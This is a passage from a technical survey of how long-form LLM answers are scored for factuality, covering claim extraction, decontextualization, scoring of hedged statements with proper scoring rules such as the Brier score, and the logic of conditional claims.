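Partial credit can also give a high score to a false statement that has many accurate qualifiers. Suppose the year and the exclusion are right but the population is wrong. If the verifier marks only the number as wrong, TriQua's rule again gives 2/3, so it penalizes a wrong population no more than a wrong year. Yet the answer contains no correct information about France's population, and "Time: 2026" is neither true nor false on its own. RefChecker would probably give 0/3, because its second and third triples repeat the wrong number.

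The scheme can represent many kinds of qualifiers, including causes, sources and conditions, while words like "may" stay inside the relation. But a qualifier can modify only the base triple, not another qualifier. This limit mattered more in abstract texts such as LongFact answers, where qualifiers modified other qualifiers more often. Two language models acting as judges found misused qualifiers in 1.6% to 2.2% of the facts from LongFact answers, compared with 1.1% to 1.3% of those from biographies.

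To test the scores, Liu and colleagues used 157 ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, for which human fact-checkers had established the share of supported facts. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, the mean absolute error against the human score was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. The gap between the best and worst systems is less than one percentage point, which is very small next to average errors of more than eight points. RefChecker also ranked the biographies slightly better than TriQua did.

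TriQua had the lowest error with all five models tested, which makes it less likely that its advantage is due to chance alone. But all the models scored the same 157 biographies, so the five results are not independent.

Small units also have an advantage because the human scores are shares of atomic facts. A system that counts details separately should come closer to such a score than one that rejects a whole sentence for one wrong detail. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they kept TriQua's extraction but scored each triple and its qualifiers as one claim, the error rose from 0.082 to 0.092, slightly above VeriScore's. TriQua's advantage over VeriScore therefore seems to come from how it counts, but the comparison can't establish that this way of counting is right. VeriScore might well have come closer to human scores based on whole sentences.

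The form of the claims matters more on harder texts. For the biographies, the judges found that at least 99% of each system's claims followed from the text. On LongFact, the stricter judge accepted 98% of TriQua's claims, 96% of VeriScore's and 91% of RefChecker's. RefChecker's three slots are enough to state where someone was born, but they are a poor fit for a sentence about a subject like attachment theory.

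### Putting the context back

Decontextualization, which rewrites each claim to add context, can spread an error to claims that splitting had separated from it. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze give the example of a biography that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. An extractor splits this into three claims, that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false. But after decontextualization, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" and the third also mentions the 1930s, so the one error makes all three claims false.

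DnDScore addresses this problem by keeping the small claim separate from its context. The verifier receives the reference document, plus the rewritten claim as context, and judges whether the small claim is true. Similarly, FActScore's human fact-checkers read each fact together with its original sentence. The DnDScore paper also introduced DnD, the extractor from the BingCheck comparison.

Wanner and colleagues ran their tests on FActScore's biographies written by 12 models, using a verifier based on a small LLaMA model. They varied the claims and the context, and the table shows the average share of claims that the verifier accepted in each case.

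| What the verifier judges | Context shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small claim | None | 33.0% |
| Small claim | Original sentence | 41.5% |
| Small claim | Its rewritten version | 46.4% |
| Rewritten claim | None | 46.0% |
| Small claim from a rewritten sentence | None | 44.6% |
| Small claim from a rewritten sentence | The rewritten sentence | 61.5% |

So the same biographies could look one-third or nearly two-thirds accurate. With DnD's claims, adding context changed 17% of the verdicts, almost always from false to true. Some of these changes are clearly right, because no verifier can confirm "She has appeared in several television series" without knowing that "she" is Susan Sarandon.

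These experiments measured how verdicts changed but didn't compare them with human labels, so the higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The prompt's instruction is to answer "based on the given reference document and context", but the context comes from the response under evaluation and usually repeats the claim. A weak verifier might accept the claim simply because the context states it, which would also turn many verdicts from false to true and very few from true to false.

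Such a verifier can be unreliable, as one of the paper's own examples shows. It rejected the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family, then accepted a rewritten version that also wrongly called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, his brother-in-law. The DnDScore prompt at least specifies which part of the rewritten claim to verify.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. One of their examples comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is easy to understand on its own. But a search might find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was true in the context of the podcast. By contrast, a claim about "the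 court" that halted the Florida recount and helped to secure Bush's presidency sounds incomplete, but it needs no added context because only one court fits the description.

In their test, a language model first writes the fullest version of the claim that the context allows, or marks the claim as already complete. The pipeline then searches separately for evidence on the short and full versions. Finally, a verifier judges each version against its own evidence. If the short version passes, the verifier also checks whether the evidence for it supports the full one.

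The result is undesirable if only one of the short and full versions of a claim passes, unless the full version fails on its own evidence but passes on the short version's evidence. In that case, the short version just made a better search query. The result is also undesirable if both versions pass but the short version's evidence doesn't support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass on evidence about John Miller, who designs buildings, when the text meant Stephen Miller, as the architect of Trump's immigration policies.

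With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had a desirable result, compared with 78.4% for DnD, 78.3% for VeriScore and 78.2% for SAFE. With Bing, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. The extractors differ even less in the share of claims whose verdict changed in either direction when context was added. With Google, this share was 11.5% for Claimify, 11.9% for VeriScore, 12.5% for SAFE and 13.0% for DnD, so about one verdict in eight depended on missing context for every extractor. The true share may be lower, because two searches can return different pages and change the verdict even when the added context is irrelevant.

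The test also can't detect every missing qualifier. It requires the full version to imply the short one, as "Engineers replaced the cables in 1974" implies "Engineers replaced the cables". "The bridge probably opened in 1931" doesn't imply "The bridge opened in 1931", so the test can't detect a missing hedge, or a missing "if" for the same reason. Metropolitansky and Larson's separate check of whether each claim follows from the text would have to catch these errors.

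### Whether splitting helps the verifier

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, asked whether to split a text into claims at all. They combined three extraction prompts with three verifiers and compared the results with those from checking the text whole. The task was to give the whole text a single label, supported or unsupported.

Whether splitting claims helped depended largely on the verifier. On single claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splits raised the balanced accuracy of the weak verifier AlignScore from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of the stronger MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.) VeriScore's and WiCE's prompts lowered MiniCheck's accuracy less.

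Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Splitting reduces the complexity from k_o to k_d, which makes each judgment easier, but it also introduces errors. If E is the combined error rate from splitting and repeated searching, and e_r the error rate of a single search, splitting helps when

$$A(k_d)(1-E) > A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Suppose E is 15% and e_r is 5%. If the simpler pieces raise a weak verifier's accuracy from 60% to 75%, its overall accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. But a strong verifier that improves from 90% to 94% on those pieces drops from 86% to 80% overall.

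Hu and colleagues varied the length of the text and the number of pieces it was split into, though they didn't measure these error rates. For one-claim texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For five-claim texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of pieces was never larger than the number of claims in the text.

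They also inspected cases in which splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found four types of error:

- **Omission:** the claims leave out a key detail or a logical relationship, such as a cause or a comparison.
- **Ambiguity:** a claim contains a vague reference, such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations".
- **Over-decomposition:** the claims repeat one another or spell out trivial facts.
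- **Altered meaning:** a claim adds to the original or contradicts it.

FActScore's prompt tended to split text too finely, and VeriScore's tended to leave out information. Many of these errors were avoidable. When Hu and colleagues asked a model to find and correct the errors in FActScore's splits, balanced accuracy on one set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Checking the answers whole gave 65.3%.

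The models in that study are old now, but newer ones show a similar pattern on short texts. Liu and colleagues tested claims that came with their evidence, so no search was needed. With Qwen3.5-397B, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for RefChecker. With a smaller model from the same family, the lead over TriQua grew to four points. A strong verifier apparently doesn't need a single sentence broken down when the evidence is supplied.

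Combining the verdicts on a text's parts is part of the difficulty, because a text usually counts as supported only if every part is. A verifier that is right about 95% of parts, with independent mistakes, judges all five parts of a five-part text correctly only 77% of the time. One wrong rejection is enough to fail a true text. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in TriQua, whose performance fell mainly because it rejected supported claims.

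*Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested the rule on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For four models, splitting the second sentence and combining the verdicts reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. However, 89.2% of the second sentences contained only one fact, so there was nothing to split. If the whole loss came from the remaining 1,057, accuracy on those fell by about six or seven points.

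Huang then trained small models on individual facts and replaced the strict rule with one that adds up the probabilities for all parts. On sentences with three facts, the best one reached 86.6%, compared with 76.5% for the same model trained on whole sentences. However, there were only 149 such sentences, and the new training made results worse on the 25 sentences with four facts.

Better verdicts on the parts would not fully fix the all-or-nothing rule, which would still pass the bridge answer's false "because". Wrong verdicts also do somewhat less damage to atomic-fact scores than these studies suggest. If a verifier wrongly rejects one of five true claims, factual precision falls to 0.8, whereas the all-or-nothing rule fails the whole text.

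*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only some sentences. The system links the entities in a sentence to form a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence leaves some links unsettled, the system turns them into new claims with the relevant modifiers, searches again, and checks those claims.

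Wang and colleagues scored each system by multiplying its balanced accuracy by the share of sentences that received a verdict. ElementCheck had the best average score with all five models. With GPT-4o-mini, much of its lead over VeriScore came from covering more sentences. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, they did about equally well at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore). ElementCheck did better when the systems also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from unsettled ones (57.1% against 51.8%).

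This comparison has the opposite bias to TriQua's. The reference labels are for whole sentences, so Wang and colleagues had to match VeriScore's claims to sentences and combine their verdicts, and a sentence failed if any of its claims was rejected. VeriScore still tied, which is a good result given this disadvantage.

The rule for choosing which sentences to split seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues chose the same share of sentences for the detailed check at random, by length or by number of entities, balanced accuracy was 65.1% to 65.7%, compared with 66.1% for the graph rule. The second search made a much larger difference. In a version that used it without the graph rule, balanced accuracy rose from 55.3% to 70.5%, and the share of unsupported sentences caught rose from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of results from the first search did not help. Splitting may therefore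 be most useful for finding evidence, because a narrow claim makes a better search query than a long sentence.

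## Scoring hedged claims

Even if the extractor keeps every hedge, the verifier still has to decide how to score hedged claims that turn out to be wrong. For example, a text might say "The bridge probably opened in 1931" when the bridge opened in 1932. The year is wrong, but the writer only said "probably". How to score the sentence depends first on what the hedge does in it, and then on what the evaluator wants to reward.

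### What a hedge can mean

Writers use hedges for at least four purposes, and each calls for a different check.

| Sentence | What the hedge does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge probably opened in 1931. | States the writer's confidence | Whether it opened in 1931, and whether "probably" was the right level of confidence |
| Some records suggest that the bridge opened in 1931. | Reports weak evidence | Whether such records exist, and whether better ones disagree |
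| Floods can close the lower deck. | Describes what sometimes happens | Whether a flood has closed it, or would do so under the operator's rules |
| The bridge is about 40 meters high. | Approximates a quantity | Whether the true height is close enough to 40 |

The second sentence could be true even if the bridge opened in 1932, because an old newspaper might give the date as 1931. A single closure would confirm the third sentence, however rare floods are. In the fourth, the writer may be certain of the height and only rounding it, so the sentence is correct if the height is 41 meters but not if it is 60.

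Goldin and colleagues' annotation scheme has separate labels for several of these. Annotators record the speaker's confidence as high, medium or low, note whether the speaker cites a source, and mark each number as accurate, estimated or obscure. But a single label for hedges covers "often", "sometimes", "approximately" and "up to", which a verifier would have to check in different ways. The verifier would need an example for "sometimes" and a margin of error for "approximately". "Up to" sets a limit, so "a grant of up to 4,000 shekels" fits a grant of 1,000 but not one of 5,000.

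One sentence can also contain several kinds of hedge. Bakhshi (2026) gives this example in *Saying More Than They Know*: "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." "Some studies suggest" describes the evidence. "May" could mean that nobody knows whether the effect exists, or that it exists but only in some people. A verifier that finds one study of the effect can confirm that somebody has suggested it, but not that it exists.

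Claims about unnamed studies are also hard to look up. Song and colleagues' annotators marked one claim about a 2019 systematic review as inconclusive because it did not identify the review, and a claim about "some studies" is even less specific.

Some expressions of doubt, such as general remarks about how complex a matter is, aren't attached to any particular claim. Bakhshi calls these performed hesitancy. In a comparison of 225 argumentative texts, they were twice as dense in language models' writing as in people's, though this may be partly because the prompt asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. An extractor can safely discard such remarks, so VeriGraph's rule against hedging text makes sense for them, but not for words like "probably" that qualify a particular claim.

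### Four ways to score "probably"

Let X be the claim without its hedge ("The bridge opened in 1931"), and let p be the probability that X is true. Because the bridge is already finished, p can be understood as the share of similar claims by the same writer that turn out to be true. Assume that the verifier makes no mistakes.

**Removing the hedge** gives a credit of 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false, so the expected credit is

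$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

A pipeline that follows VeriGraph's rule gives a hedged claim the same expected credit as a flat assertion of that claim. Training a model on this score therefore doesn't reward hedging, and if users prefer confident answers, that preference favors dropping hedges. Hedging every sentence doesn't change the score either.

**Keeping the hedge and checking whether X is possible** gives an expected credit close to 1, because a claim fails only if the evidence rules it out, which is rare. The evidence contradicted fewer than 3% of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked. If every claim had contained "may" and the annotators had accepted anything the evidence left open, about 97% would have passed.

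This treatment rewards blanket hedging more than any other does. Each hedged claim also counts toward recall, so a model could raise both the precision and the recall in F1@K by adding "may" to guesses. TriQua keeps "may" in the claim, but the result then depends on how strictly the verifier reads it, and even Song and colleagues' annotators disagreed on whether "could" supports "can".

**Dropping the claim** removes it from both the numerator and the denominator of factual precision. On average, this raises precision whenever the claim's probability of being correct, p, is less than the current precision, P. A model with a precision of 0.8 can therefore expect a higher score if it hedges any claim it has less than an 80% chance of getting right. It can reach a very high score by hedging everything except its safest statement. F1@K limits this, because below the target K, hedging raises the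 expected score only if p is less than about half the current score.

At the selection stage, Claimify drops many sentences that contain "could". Short-answer benchmarks do something similar when they exclude questions that a model declines to answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. Guessing is the best strategy for the first measure, while the second encourages hedging.

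**Reading the hedge as a probability** requires a number q for each word, for example 0.7 for "probably" and 1 for a flat assertion. The evaluator can then use the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared difference between q and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The writer can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain X is. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the writer does best by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

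The table compares the treatments for three values of p, with "probably" read as 0.7. The last two columns are penalties, not credits.

| Chance that X is true | Hedge removed | "X is possible" checked | Claim dropped | Brier penalty for "probably X" | Brier penalty for flat X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | about 1 | not counted | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | about 1 | not counted | 0.21 | 0.30 |
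| 0.50 | 0.50 | about 1 | not counted | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Under the Brier score, "probably" reduces the penalty for uncertain claims and increases it for near-certain ones. If a writer can choose only between "probably" and a flat assertion, hedging is better when the claim's probability of being true is below 0.85, the midpoint between the probabilities assigned to the two wordings. Hedging every claim therefore worsens the score of a writer who knows a lot.

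The squaring matters because if the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best choice would always be q = 0 or q = 1. A writer with a 60% chance of being right would do best to claim certainty.

The Brier penalty has a drawback for long texts, where the writer chooses what to mention. A claim that isn't there has no penalty, so an evaluator who adds up penalties rewards silence. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use a version that avoids this. Their system answers questions from retrieved documents and from what a language model remembers. It writes down the remembered facts as notes and attaches a hedge to each one. In the simplest case, a note with stated confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² if it is true and loses c² if it is false, for an expected reward of

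$$2pc - c^2$$

The expected score is highest at c = p, where it equals p², so a more reliable fact scores higher. Leaving the note out scores zero, so an honest hedge never scores worse on average than leaving the note out.

Pham and Tran then change the weights so that a true note gains up to 2 points if it helps to answer the question and up to 0.25 if it doesn't, while a false note still loses up to 1. This makes the rule improper, because a note with a 50% chance of being true now scores best on average with a stated confidence of 67% if it is helpful and 20% if it isn't. That may suit a system meant to draw attention to useful facts, but an evaluator who wants honest hedges has to give a claim the same weight whether it turns out true or false.

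Evaluators can also discourage overconfidence without interpreting hedge words, by penalizing a wrong answer more than a missing one. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, which compares a response with a list of required facts. A response gains one point for a fact it gets right, half a point for one it gets partly right, and nothing for one it leaves out. A contradiction loses two points and counts as two facts in the denominator. With a long list and a score between 0 and 1, attempting a fact raises the expected score only if the model has at least a 67% to 75% chance of getting it right. This discourages bad guesses, but it also encourages the model to omit a fact it has a 60% chance of getting right, even though stating it with "probably" would have been informative to the reader.

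### Long answers that admit uncertainty

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves uncertain claims out of the main score and grades them separately. It splits a response into supported, refuted and uncertain claims. Factual accuracy is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and refuted claims. Uncertain accuracy is the share of uncertain claims for which the uncertainty was warranted.

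One method tests whether a model's uncertainty about a claim was warranted by turning the claim into a short question, such as when a company was founded, and asking the same model. If the model answers incorrectly, the uncertainty was justified. The method excludes vague statements of uncertainty, such as not being sure about someone's early life, because a model could make those about almost anyone.

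They also trained two small models to express uncertainty. GPT-4o rewrote some of the refuted claims in the models' own answers as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born." The models first learned to imitate these answers, and a second training stage then penalized uncertainty about supported claims.

On biographies, factual accuracy rose from 51.9% to 71.4% for Llama 3 8B, and incorrect claims per response fell from 20.4 to 4.8. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. But these figures imply that supported claims also fell, from roughly 22 to 12 for Llama and from 18 to 12 for Mistral. Part of the improvement came from making fewer claims, a change that factual accuracy doesn't measure.

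Uncertain accuracy is also hard to compare across topics. About 61% of the original Mistral model's biography claims were false, so admissions of ignorance placed at random would often have looked warranted. The trained model scored 80.7% on biographies. Its 54.6% on LongFact is lower but probably a greater achievement, because only about 14% of the original claims there were false.

A model could still get a perfect uncertain accuracy by expressing uncertainty once, about something obscure. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next benchmark, addresses this by specifying what each answer must cover. It has about 4,000 long-form questions on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. A question about a film might ask for its director, release date, running time and awards. The researchers asked the model a separate short question about each aspect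 five times and counted the aspect as known if at least one answer was correct.

LoGU uses five measures. The table shows the long-form results for Llama 3 8B, first with only an instruction to express uncertainty, then after training with LoGU's method.

| Measure | Definition | Instruction only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Correct aspects among those stated with certainty | 58.0% | 51.5% |
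| Uncertain accuracy | Unknown aspects among those flagged as uncertain | 41.2% | 59.6% |
| Known-to-correct rate | Known aspects answered correctly | 81.6% | 57.6% |
| Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Unknown aspects flagged as uncertain | 1.1% | 40.7% |
| Expression accuracy | Known aspects answered correctly plus unknown aspects flagged, out of all aspects | 50.7% | 51.1% |

The trained model flagged far more of the facts it couldn't give correctly, but it also stopped giving many correct answers, so expression accuracy hardly changed. Factual accuracy fell, although similar training in LoGU had raised it by almost 20 points. One possible reason is that the earlier prompts let the model choose which facts to include, so it could improve its accuracy by avoiding difficult ones.

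All ten models that Yang and colleagues tested did badly without training. In long answers, none flagged more than 6% of the aspects it did not know, even though the prompt asked for uncertainty. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

We can also estimate from the published rates what share of the aspects each model didn't know. For GPT-4 the share is about 15%, and 13.8% of the aspects it flagged were unknown, so its flags were no better than random. Qwen2-7B had the highest uncertain accuracy, 57.8%, but about half of all the aspects were unknown to it. Llama 3 70B did better relative to chance, with an uncertain accuracy of 40% when about 23% of the aspects were unknown.

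These measures make blanket hedging easy to recognize. When Llama 3 8B was given examples of answers with and without uncertainty, it flagged 92.1% of unknown aspects in short questions but answered only 13.9% of known ones correctly. Factual accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because it rose from 63.3% to 69.1%.

Neither benchmark is suited to "probably", because both treat uncertainty as all or nothing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly each time. UNCLE would count the fact as unknown only if all five answers were wrong, so an honest expression of doubt would count as warranted only about 3% of the time. LoGU uses only one answer, so the same doubt would count as warranted half the time. If the chance of a correct answer were 20%, doubt would count as warranted 33% of the time under UNCLE and 80% under LoGU.

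The LoGU-trained models also learned to write "I am not sure when she was born" instead of "She was probably born in 1974". The first sentence contains no year to check, so leaving it out of the count is reasonable. But the reader loses a guess that might have been useful, and a good guess would not raise the score on these measures.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

For hedges about evidence, such as "studies suggest X", whether the writer described the evidence fairly matters more than whether X is true. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measure this for long reports with citations. They call a claim smoothed if part of the evidence supports it but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

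The SmoothScore pipeline extracts a report's main conclusions with their stated confidence, scope and qualifications. One language-model agent searches the cited documents for support, and another looks for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The pipeline groups the findings by topic, and a judge rates the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Unlike the check for "X is possible", SmoothScore can fail a claim even when every cited document partly supports it.

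On one set of research questions, 27% of the claims in reports by OpenAI's Sol 5.6 scored 3 or higher for overstatement, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge is probably too severe at this threshold, since a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims the judge had scored that high. Two annotators gave identical scores to 58% of 73 claims and were within one point of each other on 96%.

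Singha Roy and colleagues also tried to reduce smoothing. Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited, so it often lacked the text that would show how strong the evidence was. Instructions to match claims to the evidence lowered its share of smoothed claims from 61% to 44%. Providing the full documents without those instructions lowered the share to 51%, and doing both lowered it to 25%.

The better claims didn't necessarily contain more hedge words. In one report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, the original claim was that protection of important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". It scored 4 because the cited documents also supported freezing. The new version presented both as options and scored 1. Adding "probably" to the original would have weakened the claim but still left out the evidence for freezing.

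SmoothScore is better suited to detecting overconfidence than excessive caution, because the definition of smoothing covers only claims that are too strong. A report that puts "some evidence suggests" before every well-established result might therefore score well, although the judge also considers whether a claim omits or understates findings.

### Turning hedge words into numbers

Computing a Brier score requires a probability for each hedge. Researchers have taken these probabilities from studies of readers or asked a language model to supply them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table from a 2022 psycholinguistic study that gives each hedge a range of probabilities, since people don't agree on a single value. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a language model wrote 50 versions of each answer, ranging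 from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and people annotated them.

*MetaFaith* (2025) has a language model rate how assertive a statement is, from 0 to 1. The prompt includes some example rankings, which place "almost certain" above "very good chance", "likely" above "probable", and "chances are slight" above "highly unlikely". The last ranking makes sense for the probability of an event, but "highly unlikely" is a confident statement that something is false. A verifier that used the rating as the writer's confidence could mistake a firm denial for hesitation.

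Much of this work compares the wording with the model's own confidence instead of with the truth. To estimate that confidence, researchers usually ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives each step s of a model's reasoning the score

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

where D is how decisive the wording is and C is the model's confidence. The plain difference is harmless here because C is an estimated probability, not an outcome of 0 or 1, so the score is highest when D equals C. But a model that flatly asserts a falsehood it firmly believes gets full marks, so this can't replace a check of the facts.

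Averages of F can also be misleading. A model that never hedges would average 0.95 if it were fully confident in 90% of its statements and had a confidence of 0.5 in the rest. Gal Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore first average F within each level of confidence, so that a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure.

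Such low scores could mean that models use hedges consistently but differently from people. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing each hedge, then checked how well these averages predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

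The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a number derived from one kind of question could be far off for another.

A model can have a small error even when its hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence varied very little between hedges. If a model is about equally confident whichever hedge it uses, its confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn almost nothing from its choice of hedge.

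Critics of numerical readings can point to these results and to how people's use of hedges varies with language, culture and context. A common reply is that the evaluator only needs to rank hedges by the confidence they express. If claims with "almost certainly" are true more often than claims with "possibly", the hedges are informative whatever their exact values.

Liu and Cohan's results support this only partly. The order of a model's hedges was fairly stable across datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But they included the absence of a hedge as a category. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't change for one small model. Much of the apparent stability therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. They measured this on brief answers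 with at most one hedge per sentence, and the order may be less stable in long answers.

Even coarse differences can be useful. Pham and Tran's system puts a verbal hedge on each remembered fact before a language model reads it and writes the answer. When they removed the confidence from the wording, the score (correct minus wrong answers per 100 questions) fell by 7.1 to 9.3 points. But the order of a writer's hedges isn't enough to tell whether the writer hedges too much, because two writers could rank their hedges the same way even if "probably" means 60% to one and 95% to the other.

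A small error in reading a hedge also adds little to the expected Brier score. Reading a hedge as q when the true probability is p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. If p is 0.7, reading "probably" as 0.6 or 0.8 adds 0.01, and reading it as 0.5 or 0.9 adds 0.04. An evaluator who removes the hedge because any number would be imprecise is in effect reading it as 1, which adds 0.09, more than any of these estimates.

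The evaluator could reduce the error further by estimating a separate value for each model from its own use of the word. But a model that writes "perhaps" when it is 95% sure would then seem perfectly honest, even though it leaves readers with unnecessary doubts. If the score is meant to reflect what readers learn from a text, the evaluator should base the values on how people understand the words, and test a range of them to show how much the result depends on that choice.

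## Scoring conditional claims

Medical answers are full of conditional advice, since the person answering often can't examine the patient. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how claim extraction can go wrong on such advice. In one example, an answer tells a patient that "if the tests are rare or uncommon", they may recommend a specialist who knows those tests better. With FActScore's prompt, GPT-4o-mini extracted three claims: "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist".

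The first two claims assert the antecedent, which the writer only supposed. The third states the consequent without its condition, which turns a recommendation for some patients into one for everyone. The naive extraction of the bridge answer made the same two errors when it returned "The river floods" and "The lower deck closes".

These errors tend to push the score in opposite directions. An asserted antecedent will usually fail, because no medical source can show that one patient's tests are rare, but a detached consequent may well pass. Huang and colleagues noticed that their verifier wrongly accepted some overly general claims because many passages in the medical corpus seemed relevant to them. For example, an extractor might reduce "If you aren't pregnant, you can take ibuprofen" to "You can take ibuprofen". Many sources would seem to support the shortened claim, but it is unsafe advice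 for a pregnant reader.

### What would make a conditional true?

Keeping the conditional whole avoids both errors, but the verifier then needs a criterion for when it is true, and philosophers still disagree about what that is. Suppose a news summary says "If the strike goes ahead on Friday, the trains will stop", but the union then calls off the strike and the trains run as usual.

The simplest theory treats the sentence as a **material conditional**, which is false only if the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. There was no strike, so the sentence counts as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a good argument for this theory. If you know only that at least one of two balls in a bag is red, you can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is, without knowing of any further connection between them.

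The theory works well in mathematics but badly for uncertain events. "If the strike goes ahead, the trains will run as usual" also counts as true when there is no strike. With A for the strike and B for the trains stopping, the probability that the material conditional is true is

$$P(A \supset B) = 1 - P(A)\,(1 - P(B \mid A))$$

Suppose the strike has a 10% chance of going ahead, and the trains would stop in only 20% of such strikes because managers can drive them. The claim that the trains will stop if the strike goes ahead then has a 92% chance of counting as true, even though it is probably wrong about what a strike would do. A model could raise its score by attaching bad guesses to unlikely conditions.

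The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material conditional by arguing that the conditionals it counts as true but that seem wrong are true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people also reject these conditionals in their own thinking, where there is no audience to mislead. Grice's defense doesn't help an evaluator much anyway, because a score that rewards misleading sentences is not very useful.

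In Robert Stalnaker's theory, a conditional is true if its consequent holds in the **nearest case** where its antecedent holds, meaning a possible situation that otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one. So "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" can be true or false even if nobody touches the wire, depending on whether the wire is live. Similarly, the strike sentence is false if managers would have kept the trains running.

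This is probably closest to what a fact-checker wants to know, but the nearest case can be hard to identify. If the union called off the strike because few drivers supported it, the nearest strike might be a small one that hardly affected the trains. Once the strike is off, the evaluator is also judging whether the trains *would have* stopped, and VeriScore's extraction prompt excludes statements of that form.

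Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, proposed to analyze reasoning with conditionals by asking when a statement is justified instead of when it is true. In the probabilistic version of this approach, how far a speaker may assert "If A, B" depends on the probability of B given A:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)}$$

For the strike sentence this is 20%, however unlikely the strike is. Edgington (1986) argues that conditionals are neither true nor false. If that is right, FActScore's question to the verifier, "True or False?", has no correct answer for a conditional.

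It is tempting to keep the question and simply say that the conditional is true with probability P(B | A). David Lewis proved that this fails if the conditional is an ordinary proposition, one that is always either true or false. Write the conditional as A → B, and suppose its probability equals P(B | A) for any reasonable set of beliefs. The rule must then still hold after someone learns whether the trains stopped. If they learn that the trains stopped, the conditional has a probability of 1, and if they learn that the trains ran, it has a probability of 0. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives

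$$P(A \to B) = 1 \cdot P(B) + 0 \cdot P(\neg B) = P(B)$$

So "If the strike goes ahead, the trains will stop" would always be exactly as probable as "The trains will stop", which is absurd, because a strike can affect the trains.

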